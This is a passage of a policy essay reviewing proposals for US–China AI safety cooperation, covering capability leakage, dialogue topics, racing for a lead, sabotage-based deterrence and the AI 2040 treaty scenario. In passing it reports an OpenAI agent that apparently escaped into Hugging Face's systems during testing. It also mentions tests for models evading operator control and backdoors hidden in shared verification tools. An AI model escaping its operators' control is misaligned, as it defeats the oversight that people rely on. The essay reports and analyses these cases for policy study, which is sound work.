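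Talks between the two governments would aim to make both countries' systems safer, which would lower the risk of a disaster that spreads across borders, and to let each side see what the other is doing about safety. Without such information, Sheehan expects leaders in both capitals to assume that the other side has abandoned caution to win. In the stag hunt, that assumption alone is enough to start a race.

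Officials would exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities and warnings about new threats. Experts who do not formally represent their governments could discuss less sensitive matters in Track II dialogues. The United States has been researching frontier safety for longer, while China has more experience with regulation. Over four years, China has built a system of mandatory registration and testing that now extends to labels on AI-generated content and rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how this system works, but he does not want it to copy the system, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech and limited government.

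Sheehan thinks the talks should build each side's confidence that the other understands the technology, its risks and the remedies. He considers trust between the two powers unrealistic and unnecessary. Suppose Chinese officials say that they take some risk "very seriously" and are testing for it. The Americans cannot simply believe them, but a detailed conversation will often reveal whether the officials have thought hard about the risk. This seems right, since technical competence is difficult to fake in front of experts. But governments sometimes run risks that they understand well. Sheehan concedes that understanding does not guarantee action, and he would weigh it alongside the other side's interests.

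Some former US officials make a more self-interested case for the same talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and they will share little if they expect the US side to gather intelligence.

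Sheehan's one firm condition is that China must not offer more safety in return for looser American controls on chip exports. Making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and he doubts that any government would make that effort as a half-hearted concession. If Chinese officials intend only a concession, he thinks the Americans should walk away. His reasoning is persuasive for research, which people rarely do well against their will, but less so for actions that outsiders can observe. A government could, for example, publish test results as its side of a bargain.

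Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, does not ask for such a trade. But Xiao says that progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, and that it would help if neither government imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. An American administration that kept the two subjects strictly apart might see no contradiction in announcing new chip controls the week before the talks, but Xiao's account suggests that Beijing would.

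Contacts among researchers are the best evidence that such exchanges can survive hostility between governments. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has held twelve rounds since 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Private foundations pay for the dialogue, which has produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side. But the essay finds no mechanism for passing those definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards, and the dialogue may have survived partly because so little depended on it.

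### How safety work leaks capability

The main objection to cooperating on safety is that it can also give rivals knowledge that helps them build stronger AI. This capability leakage can happen in several ways.

Some techniques make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes harmful answers less likely, but also makes the model easier to steer towards any goal its owner has. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that the method works as well for instilling Chinese Communist Party ideology as for values that Americans support.

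A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model could break into a computer network. Its experts choose tasks that a real attacker would have to complete and decide what counts as success. They then have to get the model's best possible performance, a step called elicitation, because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. Finally, they score the results. A rival that receives the tasks, methods and scores has a list of the skills an attacker needs, some ways to get more out of its own model, and a score to aim at. It can adjust the model, run the test again and keep whatever raised the score, or it can train the model on the tasks themselves.

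At least one elicitation technique has already become part of ordinary development. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, which made the phrase useful to testers, and some developers now include it in their reasoning models' standing instructions.

More basic safety research can also advance capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, mainly to show whether it is safe enough to use. RAND notes that discoveries in this field have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These designs are especially useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese firms are under American export controls.

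Even a conversation with no technical detail can reveal how advanced a country's AI is. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, call this "unintended capabilities disclosure". If a developer mentions that it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its models are close to posing that danger. This is a difficulty for Sheehan, because a remark meant to reassure a rival about safety also reveals the developer's capabilities. It is unclear whether such disclosures speed up a race. Guest and Williams compare two formal models: in one, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

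Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability is sometimes hard to separate from building it. He proposes sharing techniques that add far more safety than capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity.

Let *A* be the harm a country expects from accidents and misuse of its rival's AI, and let *S* be the harm it expects from its rival's strength. Suppose sharing a safety technique lowers *A* by 25 percent and raises *S* by 2 percent. Sharing is worthwhile if 0.25*A* is greater than 0.02*S*, or if *S* is less than 12.5 times *A*. An American who fears Chinese power twenty times as much as Chinese accidents and misuse would refuse to share, while one who fears them equally should agree, even if the technique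 raised *S* by 20 percent. Much of the disagreement over leakage may therefore be about how large these two harms are relative to each other, which studying the technique will not settle.

The calculation also assumes that the rival will keep using its models as before. RAND doubts this, and compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". A more reliable model is more likely to be used in weapons or other critical systems, where its remaining faults matter more. If a technique removes a quarter of the risk from each use, total risk still rises if the rival's use of the model grows by more than a third.

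Nuclear history has precedents for both sharing safety technology with other states and withholding it. Permissive action links are devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to make an accidental war less likely. It later decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, but a method for training an AI model is much harder to separate from the skill of building one.

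Another reply to the objection is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND grants this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. In January 2025, RAND judged that American technical safety research was clearly ahead, but the gap has probably narrowed since. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that risk tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have moved closer to American and British practice. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in a column carried by Jewish World Review, though this doesn't measure their quality. As Chinese researchers catch up, the Americans risk less by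 sharing their techniques and can learn more in return.

### Which research rivals could share

RAND proposes avoiding technical matters and engaging on nontechnical topics, which it considers safer. These include procedures for managing risk, the "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause alarm, and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. China may have more to teach here than in technical work. All three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still only discussing. RAND acknowledges that nontechnical help could also encourage a rival to deploy AI faster, but such help could be given without revealing the most sensitive technical details.

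That division is easy to apply but rather coarse. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and twenty others, assesses how far cooperation in each area of technical safety research would carry four risks. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI in the world, or help a rival more than oneself. It might also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives the ratings.

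| Area of research | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

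Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a framework for what a developer should do when a model becomes dangerous. They score best because they record what both sides already know. Their weakness is political, since states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

Verification research develops ways for one party to check another's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues rate it as fairly safe for rivals to work on together because they can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to reveal. Inspectors could still see more than they should, and a partner could secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make such a backdoor harder to hide.

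Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are riskier mainly because of their content. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains specialist knowledge about making one, but rivals could freely share tests for false or biased answers, which contain no such knowledge. Infrastructure means the tools and computers that safety researchers use. A partner could also use a shared computing cluster to train military systems, although the others would have a better chance of noticing. General software for running tests carries much less risk.

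These ratings are informed judgments, and the paper reports no measurements behind them. No area scores worse than moderate on anything, and the paper does not advise governments to avoid the two riskier areas altogether. It also does not assess how beneficial cooperation in each area would be. This omission matters because protocols transfer very little new knowledge, which makes them safe but may also limit their usefulness.

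Sheehan's proposal runs into this difficulty. One of the most valuable exchanges he can imagine is about tests for dangerous new abilities, which falls in an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. The first of his two examples is the riskier one, because a test of whether a model can discover new pathogens would contain the sort of knowledge that governments guard. His other example is a test of whether a model can deliberately escape its operator's control. Guest and Williams put technical details of tests for such abilities among their lower-risk topics, and a state that wants a stronger military AI gains little from a model that evades its own commanders. If even this seems too risky, Sheehan would move the conversation to general approaches to testing.

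Guest and Williams also find that some safety methods reveal little when shared, which is another reason not to exclude technical subjects as a class. Multi-agent safety, for example, concerns interactions between AI systems with different owners. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading programs disrupted financial markets. Research on such failures is less likely to make any single system more capable, and a country cannot easily do it alone because many of the systems involved belong to others.

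Scientists are more relaxed about sharing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It cites Bucknall's paper in calling safety research an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and argues that competitors can agree on priorities and share much of what researchers learn at little or no disadvantage to themselves. But its priorities include harder tests of cyberattack skills and studies of how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker, which are the evaluations Bucknall's paper is most careful about. OpenAI and Huawei might lose a good deal by handing over their own tests, even though they lose nothing by agreeing that the world needs them.

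### Which topics governments could discuss

Cooperation can fail even on a subject that is safe to share if one government does not care about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) therefore looked for shared concerns in 44 existing documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies and companies' rules for their own AI. The researchers read them in the original languages, recorded which risks each document raised and which remedies it favoured, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Both countries worried about systems that are unreliable or that users cannot understand, wanted many kinds of organisation to take part in governance, and saw a role for AI itself in improving safety.

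This groundwork is useful, but there are two reasons to discount it. The American side of the comparison relies on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked within hours of taking office in January 2025, before the paper appeared. An earlier version, Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, explains that the researchers set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing tensions, so the method could not have found common ground on those.

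Governments may also use the same words while pursuing different aims. In Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former American diplomat gives the example of Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". The phrase could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is a sensible response, but it cannot help if a government prefers to leave a term vague.

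Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six experts in AI safety or Track II talks, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for how feasible and how valuable a government dialogue on them would be. Both groups thought the topics valuable. But the former officials thought a productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two of them, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. With only thirteen respondents, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, the exact ratings mean little. The gap between the groups is more interesting, because the more pessimistic group had tried to reach agreements with Beijing.

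In the December 2025 slides *Harnessing AI and Emerging Technologies for Global Good*, Elham Tabassi of Brookings names three general conditions that make cooperation feasible: the issue is separable from strategic competition, both sides are vulnerable to the same catastrophe, and each can check compliance without sensitive disclosures. The table shows her list beside the others.

| Source | Topics to take up | Topics to avoid or postpone |
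|---|---|---|
| Tabassi | Extreme risks, technical standards, scientific collaboration, incident reporting | Caps on frontier models, military AI, controls on computing power, norms based on values |
| RAND | Risk management, red lines, incident reporting | Technical safety methods |
| Kimmel | Chemical, biological and nuclear threats; non-state actors | Export controls, censorship |
| Xiao | Misuse by non-state actors, testing methods, incident reporting, effects on children and jobs | None named |
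| Sheehan | Tests for dangerous abilities, experience of regulation | Trading safety for chip controls |

The lists conflict most clearly over biological weapons. Kimmel's respondents rank them near the top, and Xiao also considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising place to start, since neither government wants such people to have AI's help. Yet tests in this field are among the most sensitive to share. Some writers use "feasible" to mean that the governments' interests agree, and others to mean that the information is safe to exchange. Governments could avoid the conflict by discussing which threats worry them and what safeguards they expect of developers, while keeping the tests secret. Kimmel likewise proposes starting with exchanges of information that require little of either side and building up from there.

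Military AI is another point of dispute. Tabassi lists cooperation on it as infeasible, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Kimmel's former officials rate nuclear risk as one of the two best prospects for cooperation. The agreement meets Tabassi's condition of shared vulnerability almost as fully as possible, but it hardly meets her condition about checking compliance, since neither country will open its nuclear command system to the other. Perhaps a statement of intent needs less checking than a limit does, especially when each side would want to follow it anyway.

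Some Chinese scholars prefer less contentious subjects. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua expect more from talks about AI's social effects and its use against crime and terrorism than from talks about defence. Other writers want to start with a contested issue. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper proposes that the two countries work together on overseeing frontier open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The risks from these models cross borders, and nobody can recall a model after its release. But Chinese firms make many of the leading open-weight models, and critics in Washington already criticize Beijing for their spread. Rules for such models would burden the two countries very unequally, so a common interest in safety may not be enough for them to agree.

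Incident reporting has the widest support. Castro also includes it, along with joint research and red-team testing, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws. According to a summary by ITIF, an American think tank, he thinks none of this requires the two countries to have the same laws. In September 2026 the two governments themselves proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An incident report can describe what went wrong without explaining how to build the model, although it may still expose a weakness that a rival could exploit.

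Xiao supports the case for such channels with an incident in which, during testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai helped contain it. The incident is good evidence that one country's technology can help with another's accident, but the model was already public, so no government had to cooperate. An accident inside a secret programme would be a better test, because the state that knew about it would have the most reason to stay silent.

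Of the topics listed for exclusion from cooperation, caps on frontier models are the most consequential. A cap would be one way to prevent the extreme risks that Tabassi considers a feasible subject for cooperation, but it would also require both countries to give up some of the capability they are competing for. Sheehan would have them exchange tests and warnings while continuing to compete at full speed, and he admits that this might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

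## Secure a lead or a credible threat first

Writers less hopeful than Sheehan doubt that a rival will keep a bargain it could gain by breaking, and conclude that strength has to come first. They disagree about what the strength is for. Some want the United States so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead and China has to accept its terms. Others think no great power would let a rival get that far ahead, so they base cooperation on each side's ability to stop the other.

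### The argument for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to bring decisive military power. He argued that a narrow lead would be dangerous even for the leader, because a country only two months ahead would have to skimp on safety to stay ahead, while one with a lead of a year or two could slow down at the most dangerous point. The leader could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on its own AI, and China would have a reason to accept because it would see that it could not win.

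The argument needs four premises:

1. The most advanced AI will give its owner decisive power over other states.
2. The United States can gain a lead long enough to matter, and keep it.
3. It will spend part of that lead on safety.
4. A rival that is clearly losing will accept terms and not do something desperate.

US policy has taken up the first two and addressed the others much less. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power plants, and spread American AI abroad. In the lines that Asia Times quotes, the plan argues that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits, and that the United States must win "just like we won the space race". The United States and the Soviet Union did fly together after that race, but the Soviets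 could accept losing it because the moon landing gave the United States no lasting power over them.

The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* includes safety measures such as research on interpretability and control, tests for national security risks, and investment in biosecurity. It also lists "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". None of the listed policies provides for slowing AI development at a dangerous point or for offering China terms for an agreement.

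The plan's defenders have since grown more anxious about the lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that American technological dominance "cannot be taken for granted", according to ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He said federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee and is among the most direct current advocates of putting the race first, argues in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) for doing "whatever it takes" to win. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in September President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and that technology executives signed a separate accord.

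### How large the lead is

The size of the American lead depends heavily on what is measured. The table combines figures that Abiri collected with two newer estimates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) compares the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models on general benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity, but covers open-weight models as a group, the best of which are Chinese.

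| Measure | American lead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 0.3 points, down from 17.5 a year earlier | End of 2024 |
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 1.6 points, down from 24.3 a year earlier | End of 2024 |
| Private investment in AI | $109 billion against $9.3 billion | 2024 |
| Computing power for AI | About ten times China's | 2025 |
| Cybersecurity skills | Six to seven months | October 2026 |
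| General benchmarks | About three months | December 2026 |

The gaps on the two older tests shrank partly because the best models were nearing full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. The estimates in months are more informative, but they cover only released models. A laboratory may hold back a stronger system for some time, so the real gap could be wider.

The lead in released models is therefore a matter of months, although the United States has far more money and computing power. Abiri explains that companies publish many of their models, researchers change employers and countries, and catching up is easier than going first. The Chinese firm DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after a training run that cost about $6 million, though the total development cost was probably much higher. Hardware also leaks, and ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s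 AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

A country can also lead in capability without leading in use. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to support low-cost American models because they fear the growing dominance of Chinese ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If the largest ecosystem sets the standards, they could come from a cheap model that is a few months behind the best.

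Supporters of racing have a good answer to the evidence that leads are short. Once AI can do AI research by itself, a small lead may grow very quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has imagined doing ten years of research in one. At that speed, a country that started three months before its rival would, by the time the rival started, have made progress that previously took thirty months.

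Even so, the rival could reach the same point three months later if it moved equally fast. To make the advantage last, the leader would have to use those months to stop its rival, or keep moving faster. The American advantage in computing power matters most here, because a country with ten times the chips could run many more automated researchers. A short lead in models therefore suggests a brief advantage, while a large lead in chips suggests one that could last. Which is more likely depends largely on how soon AI research is automated.

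### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to have a lead long enough to do safety work and still convince China that it is losing. If the United States is three months ahead and takes three months to repair a dangerous flaw, it has no lead left to bargain with. A lead of a year or two might be enough, but three months looks too short unless the flaw is easy to fix.

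Companies also compete with each other. An American developer months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival may be only weeks ahead of another American developer, and it will lose business if it pauses alone. To turn the national lead into time for safety, the government would have to make all the leading firms slow down together. Current policy favors cooperation with companies over regulation. In September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The safety accord with major technology companies is voluntary, and IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) describes a report that finds Washington increasingly dependent on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. These arrangements don't require a firm to delay a model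 it considers dangerous, though it might choose to. The premise that a lead will improve safety is therefore the weakest of the four as things stand.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and the answers to it

Abiri argues against the policy on national security grounds, which its supporters consider their strongest. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to a country's security than removing any risk that oversight could remove. He rejects all three assumptions that this belief depends on: that leads last, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away.

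His strongest evidence is on leads, though he concedes that even a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. His evidence that regulation causes little delay is mixed. He reports that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent, and that the median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. But neither figure compares regulation with no regulation, since the first compares the scheme with the ordinary approval process and the second shows a regulator becoming faster. He also presents a survey as early data on AI rules, but it asked investors about digital assets.

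One of his examples supports the other side. To show that China is no regulatory "wild west", he notes that the required security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, twice Raschka's estimate of the current gap. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, which suggests that how much a rule slows developers depends a good deal on how well officials administer it.

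Abiri argues that a country that drops its safeguards exposes itself first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to weapons that small groups could build with AI's help, and eventually to systems nobody can control. If both powers drop their safeguards, each makes the other less safe, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation". He finds a milder form of this deregulation in Beijing, which dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules for generative AI in 2023 but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

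A supporter of racing can accept much of this. Putting a lead first does not require deregulation, and a country in a race has good reason to adopt rules that barely slow it down. Their stronger objection is that domestic rules protect Americans from American accidents and misuse but do nothing about Chinese power, so someone who fears that power above all will still want to be first. Abiri has a strong case against giving up safeguards that barely slow development or that prevent disasters at home, but a weaker one against a government that keeps those safeguards and refuses only the rules that would make it lose the lead.

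### Deterrence by sabotage

Even some people who take the race seriously doubt that a losing rival will accept terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a one-sided American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence because China would not wait for it to succeed. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and threaten its rivals, or lose control and threaten everyone, so its rivals have a motive to interfere in both cases.

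Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking, but under MAIM a state would disable its rival's project before it succeeded. Responses would escalate from spying to covert interference to open attack, and knowing this should discourage a bid for dominance. The deterrent works only if a state can detect a dangerous project, can stop it and is willing to do so, and if its rival believes all this.

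Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. They consider being able to stop a project the easiest condition to meet, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or protect and depend on fragile supply chains. Seeing what happens inside them is harder. The paper's main red line, the point at which a rival would intervene, is research that AI carries out entirely on its own. But companies already use AI in their research, and people's share of the work could shrink too gradually for an outsider to notice. The same data centre could also be serving customers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to find out what is happening, partly because security at most laboratories is lax. But companies have good reasons to tighten security, if only to keep out criminals, and each improvement would leave a rival less sure of what it was seeing.

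Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be precise. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, yet no state has taken the grid down. That is a fair point about wording, but both sides can see a blackout, whereas two governments could agree on the meaning of "fully automated research" and still disagree about whether it had begun. David Abecassis, one of the critics, adds that the step from automated research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. They reply that it would take months or years in most projections, which would leave time to act.

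Researchers at RAND question whether the threat deters at all, because a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as if it had stopped the project itself. Let *V* be the value of succeeding, *p* the chance that sabotage works, and *C* the further losses from trying. The state does better by carrying on than by stopping whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*. If success is worth 100 and sabotage works nine times in ten, the state should still carry on if *C* is less than 10. As the value of success rises, the response must be more certain or more painful to deter the state.

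Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. The state must still spend resources protecting its project, may choose less alarming methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses every request to explain itself. These effects would plausibly slow a rival down, but a peace that depends on deterrence requires more than delay.

Escalation is the most serious worry. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence itself, and that agreed steps and better information would reduce it. They are right that a frightened state might attack even without a doctrine that calls for it. But preparations to disable a rival's data centres look the same whether a government wants to prevent dominance or achieve it, so the security dilemma applies to the deterrent as well. Their comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear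 programme is not reassuring, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both could.

The proposal is more persuasive as a path to cooperation. Neither power is likely to accept a halt that it cannot enforce, and governments that fear sabotage have a reason to show each other that it is unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to replace spying over time, which would make mutual threat a temporary arrangement. It is unclear whether that arrangement would stay stable long enough for this to happen.

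### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a treaty with mutual threat built into its terms. The group, known for its forecasts, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Both countries first declare their AI chips and pause training of new models. They then move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Training later resumes, with companies sharing their algorithms and both governments raising a common capability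 limit together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted humans and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an enforcement mechanism called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country builds its new data centres within its rival's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal fails, both lose their machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mostly on weaknesses that already exist, whereas Plan A deliberately creates them.

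The plan also needs an American lead, but unlike Aschenbrenner's, it has the United States give up that lead to get a deal. China signs because it is losing and prefers a guaranteed tie to defeat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees a bargaining problem. The access and time that would attract Beijing are what Washington would least like to concede, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The evidence on the present gap makes it harder to judge whether China would accept a tie. A country three months behind on models has little reason to, but one with a tenth of its rival's computing power might.

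Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the most detailed criticism, which is that if the deal broke down, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it. While the deal limits software, the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (two tenfold increases, or 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (four tenfold increases, or about 600 times faster).

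Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat of destruction that is meant to prevent this. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it holds 35 percent of the world's computing power and China holds 20 percent. If China responds as agreed, both lose their active data centres and fall back on chips in storage, of which the United States has 80 percent and China 8 percent. China's computing power would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth. China would also lose the factories and robots that the plan exposes to destruction, which by then make up most of its economy. A Chinese leader might do better to join the race, and an American president who foresaw this would have less to fear from cheating.

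The threat is credible only if both governments remain convinced that uncontrolled AI is worse than those losses, even as leaders and public opinion change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes the means of destruction in detail but barely covers how the two countries would make decisions together. Forethought suggests, as one remedy, letting AI systems strike without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance for someone to notice a false alarm. Forethought prefers freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a government can allow more chips later far more easily than it can destroy chips its economy depends on.

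## Working through other states and new institutions

Deterrence and Plan A both rely on the United States and China to monitor each other. Other writers doubt that two rivals can manage this alone and would bring in third parties. Some propose using middle powers, countries with real technical skill but no prospect of dominating AI. Others propose using international organisations, and China has just founded one.

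### Structural brokerage

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues that middle powers can gain influence, which Tran calls "structural brokerage," by standing between rivals that cannot check each other's AI.

The argument starts with the difficulty of explaining an AI model's answers. A large model contains hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and someone who can read all of them may still not know why it gave a particular answer. Methods for explaining an answer afterwards can contradict one another. Image models have mistaken huskies for wolves because of snow in the background, a reason no one would have guessed from looking at the dog.

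Developers and governments also have reasons to keep models closed. An American government agency has endorsed restricting access to some models' weights if wide access proves too risky, and the EU's AI Act allows disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary". Tran therefore expects regulators to ask less about how a model works and more about whether its developer followed a sound procedure. Drug regulators already approve medicines that nobody fully understands, provided the medicines pass clinical trials and are monitored for harm afterwards. Audits, certificates and incident reports would serve the same purpose for AI.

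Influence then passes to whoever runs procedures that others trust. The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's certificates, but both might accept one from a country with good engineers and ties to each of them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states".

The comparison with medicines is weakest at this last step. A drug company hands over its trial data because the regulator can otherwise keep its product off the market, and no middle power has that leverage over Washington or Beijing. A certificate of good procedure also gives some assurance against accidents, but it shows very little about how a government intends to use the model, which may be what its rival fears most. A broker that only raised each side's confidence in the other would help in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, but not in a prisoner's dilemma,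 where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Tran's three cases each illustrate a different strategy:

- **South Korea delays and hedges.** It makes over 60 percent of the world's memory chips and relies on the United States for its security, but in 2024 more than half of its chip exports went to China. American export controls in 2022 and 2023 threatened the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix. Seoul avoided taking a side and obtained waivers that let the factories keep receiving American equipment. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.
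- **Singapore aligns selectively.** It works with each power on particular tasks, helped by its position as a hub for submarine cables and data centres. Its governance framework of 2019 joins the OECD's ethical principles to international technical standards and regional data rules, and industry groups have adopted it as a template.
- **India supplies the wording.** As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations kept some of that language. It also belongs to the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia, and adapts the group's AI principles for countries with weaker regulators.

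These cases show that middle powers have room to bargain, but in none of them does a middle power vouch for one rival's AI to the other. South Korea won an exemption for its own companies. Singapore comes closest to certification, but its framework guides firms and does not test an American or Chinese frontier model for the other government. Tran acknowledges some of these limits, calling the cases an initial exploration and network theory a vocabulary, not a tested model. Better evidence would be a decision that Washington or Beijing made because a third country had checked the other's claims.

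The room to bargain may also be shrinking. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were drafting a letter in August 2026 to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If Washington sends the letter and follows through, the countries best placed to mediate would have to give up the access to both camps that a broker needs.

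### China's plan and its new organisation

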